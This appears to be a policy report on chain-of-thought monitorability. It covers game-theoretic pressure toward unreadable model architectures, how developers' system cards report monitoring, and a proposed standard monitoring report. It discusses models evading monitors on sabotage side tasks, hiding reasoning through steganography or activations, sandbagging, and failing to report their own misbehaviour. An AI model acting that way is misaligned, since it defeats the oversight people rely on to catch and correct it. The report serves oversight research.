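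Developers can also train a model to be forthcoming, for example by having it confess afterwards to anything it did wrong. Many of the experts thought this could become a central part of oversight with enough work. But most of these methods are at an early stage, and a model that is honest in training may not be honest in use. In the experiment with reporting tools described earlier, models never reported their most serious misbehaviour.

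Pachocki hopes to combine these approaches by training monitors that have direct access to both a model's internals and its CoT. If a model wrote "these questions cover the main risks" in its CoT while a probe indicated deception, the conflict would be a reason to investigate. Developers have a reason to preserve readable reasoning while they develop probes, since the CoT can help researchers check whether a probe is detecting what they think it is.

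Readable reasoning is also persuasive. Taylor and colleagues count it among the most compelling evidence for getting decision-makers to act. A company's board can understand a sentence in which an agent plans to weaken a safety test, but it would probably find a probe score of 92% a much less convincing reason to delay a release.

### Why developers may give it up anyway

Competition could lead developers to abandon readable reasoning even if they all wanted to keep it. Suppose two developers each earn 10 while both keep it. A developer that switches alone to a more efficient, unreadable design takes business worth 3 from its rival. Each unreadable model also costs both developers 2, through accidents, lost public trust or harsher regulation. If both switch, neither gains business from the other, and the two unreadable models reduce each developer's earnings to 6.

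| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps readable reasoning | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 11 |
| A switches | A earns 11, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B stays with readable reasoning, A earns 11 by switching and 10 by staying. If B switches, A earns 6 by switching and 5 by staying. So A does better by switching in either case, and so does B. They both end up with 6, although each would earn 10 if both stayed.

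More generally, let a be the business a developer gains by switching and h the harm its unreadable model does to the developer itself. Switching changes the developer's earnings by a − h, whatever its rival does. This amount excludes the harm to the rival and any harm to the public that the developer doesn't have to pay for.

The race therefore depends on h being smaller than a, and some people at OpenAI think h could become large. Micah Carroll, who works there on preparing for AI systems that improve themselves, expects monitorability and control to soon become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing may not trust them with its most valuable work. If h were 4 in the example, switching alone would earn a developer 9, and neither developer would have a reason to switch first.

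However, a could be large, as Vegesna and Dahal's projected savings from deeper networks suggest. Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. A developer that accepts this argument might believe it has a duty to use the more efficient design, though Pachocki warns against using the argument as an excuse for recklessness.

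Developers face the same choice with each generation of models, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each of two developers will keep its models' reasoning readable until it discovers that the other has switched, then switch permanently. A developer that switches secretly earns 11 per generation until its rival finds out, and 6 after that. If it values each generation half as much as the one before, it does better by keeping reasoning readable when the rival would find out within two generations, but better by switching secretly when discovery would take three. Whether the developers can preserve readable reasoning then depends on how quickly they learn about each other's designs.

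False information could also end the cooperation, because a developer that wrongly believes its rival has switched may switch in response. According to Constantin, Pachocki said after the reports about Astra that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Nobody outside OpenAI could check those reports by looking at Astra's architecture.

### Tracking the effect of architecture

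Redwood Research proposes that companies report the opaque serial depth of their models, which would give developers and outsiders better information about how other companies design their models. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood Research wants prototypes included because companies can abandon an architecture more easily early in development.

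Outside evaluators would verify the figures but might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give staff a way to report false statements to the evaluator. It suggests stating depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. Outsiders could then interpret the figure, which they cannot do with Pachocki's comparison of Astra to GPT-4.

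Measuring depth alone could miss hidden communication between models. Agents might exchange internal activations instead of text, or store shared memories as activations, with only a small increase in depth. Under the proposal, companies would therefore also describe how their agents communicate.

Redwood Research suggests a second measure that companies could report instead of depth or alongside it. They could compare how much a new technique improves a model's general capabilities with how much it improves the model's performance without a CoT. Suppose that in past models, a 10-point gain on a capabilities index usually came with an 8-point gain without a CoT. A technique that added 5 points overall but 12 without a CoT would stand out as favouring silent reasoning. This measure could also detect training changes that don't affect depth.

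Under the proposal, companies would also share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check each company's account, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Each company would also publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning. In it, the company would explain how it identifies such architectures, what evidence would show that one is harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also wants companies to indicate how much they invest in these designs, for instance as a rough share of their research computing power.

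This would require companies to reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood Research considers justified by the public interest. The interviews would work only if employees knew about the relevant prototypes and were willing to talk. The scheme also sets no maximum depth, so a company could increase its model's depth a hundredfold and report it honestly, and competitors might respond by doing the same.

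### Limits and pledges

Some researchers want developers to agree on a limit on unmonitorable reasoning. Korbak said that the day a developer trains a frontier-scale model with such reasoning would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and hoped companies would jointly commit to preventing it. Jasmine Wang, who contributed to the 2025 paper on CoT monitorability, also called for a standard shared by several developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, urged Pachocki to help write the technical specifications, because political will alone would not be enough.

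Sheffield and colleagues' measure of depth could supply part of such a specification. For example, companies could agree not to exceed three times the depth of a particular open-weight model. That would allow a modest increase, such as the doubling of GPT-4's effective layers that Nanda said did not worry him much, but would prevent the gradual move to many loops that he does fear. It would also rule out long reasoning in continuous vectors. In the payoff example, a limit that everyone observed would remove most of the business a developer could win by switching.

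Better pretraining already lets models do more within the same number of layers, and a limit on depth would not stop this. Developers could limit no-CoT capability instead, but they would be much less likely to agree to that because it would restrict ordinary improvements in intelligence as well as unreadable designs.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI pledges that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. It does not define the limit or say what evidence would qualify. If monitorability fell sharply in the next model, OpenAI could say that the limit had not been reached, or that its new evidence of alignment was good enough. Competitors could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its word, so the pledge gives them little reason to hold back.

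In a checkable version, OpenAI might promise that a full-context monitor will catch at least 90% of misbehaviour on a fixed set of tasks while flagging no more than 1% of clean runs. OpenAI would still have to choose the tasks well and replace them as models improved. Korbak said the company believes a certain level of monitorability is required and would soon share more of its thinking.

Any limit must also settle whether a developer may trade monitorability for something else. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. OpenAI's pledge leaves room for a similar trade, but if its evidence of better alignment came mostly from reading the CoT, losing monitorability would weaken the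 evidence meant to justify the trade.

Pachocki doubts voluntary policies will be enough. He wants them to develop into widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue scaling, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. In the payoff example, a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rival, much like one that alone kept its reasoning readable, so slowdowns also need either an agreement between companies or a developer willing to accept that loss.

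## What do system cards report about monitoring today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish results on how well monitors can oversee their newest models, but each company uses its own tests, monitors and measures. Readers can compare a company's latest model with its previous one, but cannot tell which company's models are easiest to monitor.

### OpenAI

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, audits developers' disclosures. It identifies OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 as the first standard model release in which a developer reported how much a monitor gains from reading the CoT.

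OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a short chapter on the CoT. It reports average scores for CoT-only, action-only and full-context monitors on the suite of 13 evaluations, and then results on controllability. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had almost thirty pages on monitorability. OpenAI kept most of the suite and added tests in which it told Astra to hide something. It also tested parts of its production monitoring system, while the March chapter covers only a monitor set up for the evaluations. For many tasks, OpenAI read individual transcripts to find out why the scores had changed, which helps readers see when a higher score comes from a monitor's mistake rather than from the model being more open.

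The two cards are hard to compare directly, partly because OpenAI changed the monitor. OpenAI also described the CoT-only monitor's input differently: only the CoT in the March card, but the CoT and the model's inputs in the September card. Readers can't tell whether the set-up changed or the later description is just fuller.

OpenAI also changed how it reported controllability in September. Its main example used shorter CoTs, and it published results only for the three sets of academic questions, because it found them closely correlated with results on the full benchmark. The published results therefore omit the tasks with tools and programming, which are closer to the work of the agents that most need monitoring.

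Two outside organisations ran tests of Astra that are relevant to monitoring. UK AISI ran the four described earlier. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo wanted to know how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. Outside evaluators therefore need access to the reasoning of older models as well as the new one.

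OpenAI publishes little or no evidence for some of the most important claims in the Astra card. It is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's CoT and "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but readers cannot check either claim. OpenAI also reports that Astra can do many more tasks without a CoT, but the only time horizon in the card is AISI's estimate for mathematics.

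In one case, the card's wording becomes stronger than the evidence. In the overview, OpenAI writes that it has not seen evidence of steganography (hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text), but later it writes that its results suggest Astra lacks the ability. The main test behind this claim, the one with secret mathematics problems, showed that Astra failed to hide one kind of long reasoning from one monitor. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, considers the claim of inability unjustified.

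OpenAI also revises its cards after publication. According to a notice in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI updated the CoT chapter on 24 April. The notice does not explain what changed, but the chapter now uses the cross-fit filter that OpenAI researchers released that month, so its scores may differ from those in the March version.

The Astra card has a change log. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote the section on reasoning about graders and monitors, added examples and removed a chart it considered confusing. On 22 September, it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who cites a figure from a card therefore needs to include the version date.

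OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, only 75 days after the Astra card.

### Anthropic

The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no chapter on monitorability. Anthropic puts most of the relevant tests under "capabilities related to evading safeguards". OpenAI's main score measures how well a monitor can judge what a model did, whereas Anthropic mostly measures how often a model evades detection.

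Anthropic reports a stealth rate for SHADE-Arena and for LinuxArena, which is a similar test on real Linux machines. The stealth rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes its harmful side task undetected, so it depends on both the agent's skill and the monitor's. Suppose two models each have a stealth rate of 16%. The first completes the side task in 20 of 100 attempts, and the monitor catches 4 of them. The second completes it in 80 of 100, and the monitor catches 64 of them. The monitor's recall is 20% for the first model and 80% for the second.

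The monitor in both tests is Claude Opus 4.8, with the instructions Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. This makes the results more relevant to real oversight than those from a monitor designed for the test. But a stealth rate depends on the suspicion score at which a run counts as detected, and Anthropic does not report how many benign runs would exceed that threshold.

SHADE-Arena also shows that giving the monitor access to the reasoning reduced undetected sabotage by about a third. Mythos 5.1 had a stealth rate of 16–17% when the monitor could read its reasoning, compared with about 25% when the monitor saw only the outputs meant for the user. Anthropic has no version of the test with a CoT-only monitor, so the card does not show how much the reasoning would reveal by itself.

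To measure controllability, Anthropic ran its own version of CoT-Control with the original instructions and with a prompt from UK AISI that had made earlier Claude models comply more often. Mythos 5.1 had more control over its chain of thought than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that monitorability has declined.

The card also reports results from monitoring Mythos 5.1 in real use inside Anthropic. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. It also checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging and generally found no signs of it. These checks add evidence from outside staged sabotage tests, but the results include only behavior that the monitors and graders noticed.

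For faithfulness, Davies and Bearman point to a score for "unfaithful thinking" in Anthropic's automated audit of its models' behaviour. Anthropic's newer system card, for version 5.2, also includes figures on how often awareness of being tested influenced the model, but cheema criticised those figures as incomplete.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, still treated misalignment as an exploratory area of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The company's approach relied largely on testing whether models had the abilities needed to cause harm. Shah and Farquhar explain that their team built tests of stealth and situational awareness (what a model knows about its own circumstances) to assess what a model could do unmonitored and whether it could evade a monitor on tasks that require difficult reasoning. If a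 model fails such tests, a developer has some reason to think it safe even without knowing how informative its CoT is.

The October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covers monitoring in much more detail, according to Davies and Bearman. Google DeepMind tested CoT-only, action-only and combined monitors, and measured detection in honeypots, LinuxArena and a version of its own codebase. It also graded the legibility of Argon's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4. It acknowledged that Argon's monitorability had declined, but described the reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Argon's controllability was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's at equal CoT length.

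The main omission is faithfulness. Google DeepMind has studied it in research papers but does not systematically report it in its safety reports.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | g-mean² on a suite of tasks | Stealth rate on harmful side tasks | Detection in LinuxArena, an internal codebase and honeypots |
| Monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol in the main suite | Claude Opus 4.8 | CoT-only, action-only and combined monitors |
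| Value of reading the CoT | Compares all three kinds of monitor | Compares visible and hidden reasoning in SHADE-Arena | Compares all three kinds of monitor |
| Legibility | Examples, and AISI's assessment | Scores under its own definition | Grades from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Conclusions from individual tasks | Score for "unfaithful thinking" | No systematic results |
| Controllability | Three sets of questions, by CoT length | The same three sets, with two prompts | Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

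### What the audit found

Davies and Guest presented the first version of the audit at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, using cards published up to May. Davies and Bearman then extended it to mid-October. They read the three companies' latest system cards and all the research from the previous year that mentioned the CoT. They marked each company's reporting on each of five indicators as full, partial or not reported.

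All three companies got full marks for disclosing uplift, which is what a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions. They got partial marks for the other four indicators, which are outside access to the CoT and architecture, readability, faithfulness and detection of harmful behaviour. A partial mark usually meant that the company covered only one area or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

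Davies and Bearman conclude that no company reports all five indicators, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one company, so reporting all five should be feasible. The marks support only a weaker version of this argument, because although companies can publish something on every indicator, none has yet published everything the audit requires on four of the five.

The full marks for uplift also seem generous. Davies and Bearman recommend comparing three kinds of monitor across standard scenarios, but Anthropic's comparison uses only one benchmark and doesn't include a CoT-only monitor. By the audit's own description, relying on a single method would normally earn a partial mark.

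Companies with the same partial mark can differ widely in practice. On faithfulness, Anthropic and OpenAI report evaluations in their system cards and Google DeepMind does not do so systematically, yet all three get the same mark. The audit's notes on each company's practice are therefore more useful than its grid of marks. The audit relies on public documents, and it recommends that people with access to the companies' internal evidence repeat the assessment.

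### Other developers

The audit does not cover Meta, xAI or Chinese developers. The misuse table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and instructions planted in an agent's data. These tests measure how often the model does something wrong, but not whether a monitor would notice. xAI says it will explore further safeguards, including real-time safety monitoring.

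Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Fortune reported that AI safety experts criticised both. Both came out before OpenAI published its monitorability suite, so they are poor evidence of what either company would report now.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models and read their full CoTs, which is more access than outsiders have to most American frontier models. DeepSeek also disclosed the language reward it used for R1. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone what other pressure a developer put on the CoT, or whether monitorability fell during training.

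### Recurring gaps

Many of the tests are private. OpenAI released most of its original datasets in April, but it built its newer sabotage test from employees' coding sessions and took other tasks from internal benchmarks. Companies have good reasons to keep tests private, because coding sessions can be confidential and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. But an outsider who doubts a result cannot repeat the test. Sharing the private tasks with a few trusted evaluators would solve much of this problem.

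Changing a test can also change a score substantially, even when the model stays the same. In April, Mythos Preview's stealth rate on SHADE-Arena was about 3.8% with long CoTs. In the September card, Mythos Preview's rate is about 16–17% when the monitor can see the reasoning. Between the two, Anthropic switched to a newer monitor and ran an automated search for the prompts that made each model stealthiest. Anthropic reran the older models under the new conditions, so the comparison within the September card is fair. But a reader who compared Mythos 5.1's September result with Mythos Preview's April result would wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.1's stealth rate was four times as high.

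System cards report uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI gives its main controllability percentages in the text without margins of error, and the chart of AISI's time horizons shows an interval only for Astra. Some of OpenAI's task scores depend on very few cases. With three positive cases, the minimum, one miss lowers recall from 100% to 67%.

Anthropic's 95% intervals for SHADE-Arena reflect chance variation between attempts at the same 24 tasks, but not how much the result might change with other tasks. If the true stealth rate varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over 24 tasks would have a standard error of 30/√24, or about 6 points, even with unlimited attempts at each. A measured rate of 16% would then be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. Anthropic also reports the result from each model's best-scoring prompt, which is reasonable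 for a cautious estimate of what a model could do. This tends to exaggerate the rate slightly because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck, and the intervals don't account for it.

Some products don't have their own system card. OpenAI's March card covers GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro. In 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, according to Fortune, it did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots, a line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

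It makes sense for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to share a card because they have identical weights. Sharing is riskier when variants reason for different lengths of time or do different work, because both differences can affect monitorability. Dots are an example, since AISI had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task.

A good detection score also does not show whether the monitor is running, and OpenAI's CoT monitors were not running during the Hugging Face incident. In the Astra card, OpenAI states that it now also monitors external use of the model with tools. Davies and Bearman did not audit monitoring coverage, but they note that METR later found weaknesses in it.

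The companies' results are not comparable even when they use the same benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic both use versions of SHADE-Arena, but OpenAI scores the monitor's judgement, while Anthropic reports the stealth rate under the most effective prompt. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use LinuxArena, but they test different models as agents and have not agreed on a monitor or settings.

Controllability is the closest to a common measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both use CoT-Control with the same three sets of questions, and both plot the results against CoT length. To make their results comparable, they would mainly need to agree on the prompts and on a unit of length, since different companies' models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

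## What should a standard monitoring report in a system card contain?

A standard monitoring report should show how much misbehaviour a developer's monitors catch, how many false alarms they raise, and whether either has changed since the previous model. It should also disclose any changes in training or architecture that could explain a difference. Davies and Bearman's proposal for system cards covers much of this with five indicators, but a full report needs several more.

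### A chain of five conditions

Davies and Bearman describe CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each depending on the ones before it. They pair each condition with an indicator for developers to disclose.

| Condition | One way it can fail | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The CoT exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in its internal activations | Outside access to the raw CoT and to details of the architecture |
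| People can read it | The text drifts into a private shorthand | Naturalness: a legibility grade from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's computation | The model composes a justification afterwards | Faithfulness: scores on a set of tests |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor believes a bad justification | Detection: the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system |
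| The CoT adds something to the actions | An action-only monitor does just as well | Uplift: results for action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors |

For the first indicator, developers would let qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators or accredited researchers, read the raw reasoning instead of a summary. These outsiders would notice at once if the CoT disappeared, and they need the same text to check the other indicators. The July version of the proposal called only for this access. Davies and Bearman have since added architecture details, because a looped model can keep writing readable text while doing more of its reasoning outside that text.

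They also changed the naturalness indicator. The July version measured the share of reasoning tokens that a classifier labels as human language. o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" might well have passed that test, since every word is English. In the new version, a language model grades how easily a person could follow the text, and human ratings are used to calibrate the grader.

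Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. Tests with planted hints can reveal justifications composed after the fact. A model may need to write tokens to compute, even if the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting parts of the reasoning to see whether performance suffers. Paraphrasing the CoT can reveal codes hidden in its wording. Davies and Bearman want results from before and after post-training (the training that follows pretraining), so readers can see whether it reduced faithfulness.

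For detection, they ask for a set of threats that all developers share and an account of how the tested monitor differs from the one in production. For uplift, they want at least one scenario in which the CoT contains biased reasoning, such as Mythos 5's invalid arguments that its targets were simulated.

When several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where the problem began. Uplift is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a full-context monitor catches 85% of misbehaviour and an action-only monitor catches 60%, an uplift of 25 percentage points, and in the next model the uplift is only 5. This could mean that the action-only monitor now catches 80%, in which case overseers have lost nothing, or that the full-context monitor has fallen to 65%, in which case they have lost a great deal. The card therefore has to report each monitor's results as well as the difference.

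The chain is stricter than monitoring requires, because an unfaithful CoT can still reveal cheating.

### How the five were chosen

Davies compiled a list of 21 candidates with his original co-author, Oliver Guest. Davies scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and Guest reviewed the scores:

- how much the indicator reveals about monitorability
- whether a validated way to measure it exists
- whether outsiders can verify it
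- how easily developers can collect it
- how likely developers are to agree to publish it

They also consulted about ten researchers, some of whom worked at frontier developers.

Outside access to the CoT scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Davies and Bearman picked the best candidates for each link in the chain instead of the highest scores overall, so uplift made the list with 16 points. Real incidents that monitors missed scored 18 but were left out because detection scored 19 for the same link. Naturalness and coverage of the CoT tied at 18 for one link, and uplift and the computing power used per reasoning token tied at 16 for another. In both cases they chose the more direct measure.

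Only one of the five criteria concerns how much an indicator reveals, while the other four concern whether developers can and will report it credibly. Optimisation pressure on the CoT, for example, got the top mark for informativeness, and the scoring notes describe it as the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but it totalled only 12 because outsiders cannot verify it and developers consider it sensitive. The ranking is a good guide to what developers could start reporting soon, but a standard could reasonably require more.

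The scores are also rough. Davies and Bearman define just the marks 1 and 5, and say that close rankings are only indicative. The one-point gap between detection and missed incidents is too small to justify leaving missed incidents out of the report.

They do not prescribe a particular test for each indicator. The researchers they consulted advised against it, and they wanted developers to be free to use the best current methods. They also thought a requirement that did not name a test would be harder to game.

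### What the other proposals add

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report results, methodology and limitations, but did not list specific fields. They suggested four kinds of measure: how readable the CoT is, what the model can do without it, how much it affects the answer, and how often monitors catch misbehaviour. They would let a developer stop reporting an evaluation once it demonstrably has no safety value for that developer's use.

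The Frontier Model Forum has narrower evaluations in mind, which would measure the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of the CoT and score its transparency. A model could do well on all of these even if the developer's monitor was too weak to catch anything. The Forum does want the scores to affect how developers build models. For example, a developer might reject an algorithmic change that made the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

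Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each release. Redwood Research also wants reports on internal prototypes. System cards would not cover these, because developers publish cards only when they release a model. A developer might train a model with an architecture that is much harder to monitor, use it internally for a year and never publish a card for it.

General standards for AI evaluation do not fill the gaps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of agents. Monitoring tests usually involve at least one of these.

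### The model and the monitor

The first field of a standard report should give the exact model version and the reasoning effort at which the developer tested it. Readers can then tell whether the results apply to the model they use. None of the four proposals explicitly includes the effort setting. It matters because models such as Astra write less at lower effort, which gives the monitor less evidence. A developer that tested only at the highest effort could make a model look more monitorable than it is for most users.

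The next field should name the monitor, its version and its effort setting, and describe its instructions and everything it can see. Davies and Bearman ask for results by type of monitor, and OpenAI reports that its monitor for Astra was GPT-5.6 Sol, at an effort setting between high and extra high. The rest of this recommendation is an inference from how scores change when a developer switches monitors. Because of those changes, a developer should also test each new model with an older, unchanged monitor, to see whether the model has become harder to monitor, and with its best current monitor, to see how well overseers can do now.

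### Recall, false alarms and rare misbehaviour

Davies and Bearman's detection indicator is the share of harmful behaviour that a monitor misses, or 100% minus recall. Recall means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean runs that the monitor flags.

Suppose a model does a million runs and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the bad runs, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. Its g-mean² still looks excellent, at 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89.

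In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are real = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When misbehaviour is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the share of real flags only from 0.9% to 1%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase that share to about 8%, and lowering the rate to 0.01% would increase the share to 47%.

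Whether 10,089 flags is too many depends on what happens to them. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take a person about 1,680 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. But Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when having the model try again takes few resources. A developer could discard and repeat all 10,089 runs using about 1% more computation. The card should therefore also explain what happens after a run is flagged. In OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent did anything wrong.

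Developers should report a monitor's recall at the threshold they use in practice, which can flag much less than 1% of runs. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests of the system. Even if there were only ten million runs, that would be at most about one flagged run per 10,000. Recall measured at a 1% false positive rate would be a poor guide to such a system, because a monitor that flags so rarely will probably miss more.

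A very low false positive rate takes many clean runs to establish. If a monitor's true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A test with 300 clean runs and no false alarms is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, and a developer would need about 30,000 such runs to rule out a rate above 0.01%. Clean runs are much easier to collect than bad ones, so this is a reasonable requirement.

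A monitoring report should also give a confidence interval for recall. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 bad runs, a standard 95% interval is about 83% to 94%. If it catches 85 of 100 from a new model, that model might not be harder to monitor. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately or confuse different notions of performance. The report should state whether its interval accounts only for variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks or also for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

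### Results when the model tries to hide

A monitor's recall on ordinary misbehaviour does not show how well the monitor would perform against a model trying to evade it. Korbak and colleagues note that most of the risk may come from such cases, and suggest having a red team try to defeat the safeguards. A standard report should give recall on the same tasks with and without an instruction to hide, as OpenAI does in separate parts of the Astra card.

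Redwood Research would test monitoring under increasing pressure on the model to evade it, from a simple instruction to optimised prompts and then extra training. The training guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test. If recall stays high at every level, monitoring should work even against a model that tries hard to evade it. If recall falls only after heavy training, the result is less alarming than a fall under weaker pressure, but it shows that the model can learn to evade monitoring.

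None of these results measures how likely the model is to try to hide anything in deployment. To better estimate this, Redwood Research suggests studying real misbehaviour by checking whether the CoT included the decision to misbehave and the planning, what the largest omitted steps were, and whether a weak monitor would have noticed the misbehaviour. A card could briefly describe such cases, including any that monitors missed.

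### The reasoning text and what a model can do without it

Measurements of legibility, faithfulness, controllability and no-CoT capability can help explain a change in recall or predict one. The card should report each result next to the previous model's result on the same test. For example, a legibility grade of 3.6 out of 4 is hard to interpret alone, but a fall from 3.9 under the same grader suggests that the chain of thought is becoming less legible.

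Davies and Bearman treat controllability as a complement to their indicators, because a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to mislead anyone. They want developers to report how much controllability varies with the prompt, and whether models with more control are more likely to use it when they have a reason to hide something. Since longer CoTs are harder to control, the card should give results at matched CoT lengths.

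The 21 candidates include the share of hidden reasoning but leave out no-CoT capability, which Korbak and colleagues and Redwood Research both want developers to measure. A report should include it alongside the CoT monitor's recall because, as Schulz's safety case implies, recall on attacks with long CoTs doesn't cover attacks that the model can carry out without a CoT.

A time horizon can be misleading here because it is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the model may still sometimes complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task without a CoT is 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. With a horizon of 12 minutes, the chance on a two-hour task is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, which is high enough to matter, especially if the model can try repeatedly. Developers should publish the whole curve of success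 rate against task length, or at least the length at which success becomes rare.

### Training and architecture

The card should state whether any grader could see the reasoning during training. Davies and Bearman considered including this but left it out because outsiders can't verify it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such information after accidents, and a specific claim is useful even when nobody can check it immediately, because an employee or a later auditor can contradict "graders saw the reasoning in 0.3% of episodes" much more easily than "we applied no significant pressure".

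Besides the percentage of exposed episodes, the entry should state when the exposure happened, which kinds of task it affected, what the graders rewarded and how the developer looked for leaks. The percentage alone is not enough because, as Redwood Research observed about Claude Opus 4.6, a tiny exposure late in training could plausibly affect a model's behaviour. The entry should also disclose any deliberate training of the reasoning, including penalties for length and rewards for openness. These details let readers judge whether training might explain a change in the scores, though they cannot prove that it did.

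For architecture, a public card could follow Redwood Research's proposal and report opaque serial depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, with a note on how agents communicate. The card could omit details of the design, which Davies and Bearman would share only with qualified outsiders. If depth stays the same while no-CoT capability doubles, readers can first look for the cause in training or general capability.

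### Coverage and the release decision

The card should report the share of runs that are monitored, with separate figures for training, internal evaluations, internal use and external use. Even a good monitor can't detect problems in runs it doesn't read. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of scope, but the Hugging Face incident is a strong reason to include it.

If misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored runs, the share of all misbehaviour that a developer catches is recall multiplied by coverage. A monitor with 90% recall that reads 60% of runs catches 54%. The card should also include the typical delay between misbehaviour and a flag. OpenAI's monitor for software developers works alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but it does not check each action before the agent takes it. Such a monitor may act soon enough to limit a long attack, but not to prevent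 the deletion of a database.

The last field should explain how the results affected the decision to release the model. Korbak and colleagues suggest this for architectures without a monitorable CoT, but it would be useful for every model. The field should state the minimum results the developer set before testing and what it did if the model fell short. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

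### A specimen report

The figures below are all invented. They compare a new model with its predecessor, using the same tasks and an unchanged monitor. Each recall figure comes from 500 bad runs, at a false positive rate of 0.1% measured on 100,000 clean runs. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Field | New model | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Version and effort | 2.0, medium (the default) | 1.0, medium (the default) |
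| Monitor | Monitor M, version 3; sees the prompt in all tests | The same |
| Recall, action-only | 62% (58–66%) | 60% (56–64%) |
| Recall, CoT-only | 70% (66–74%) | 85% (82–88%) |
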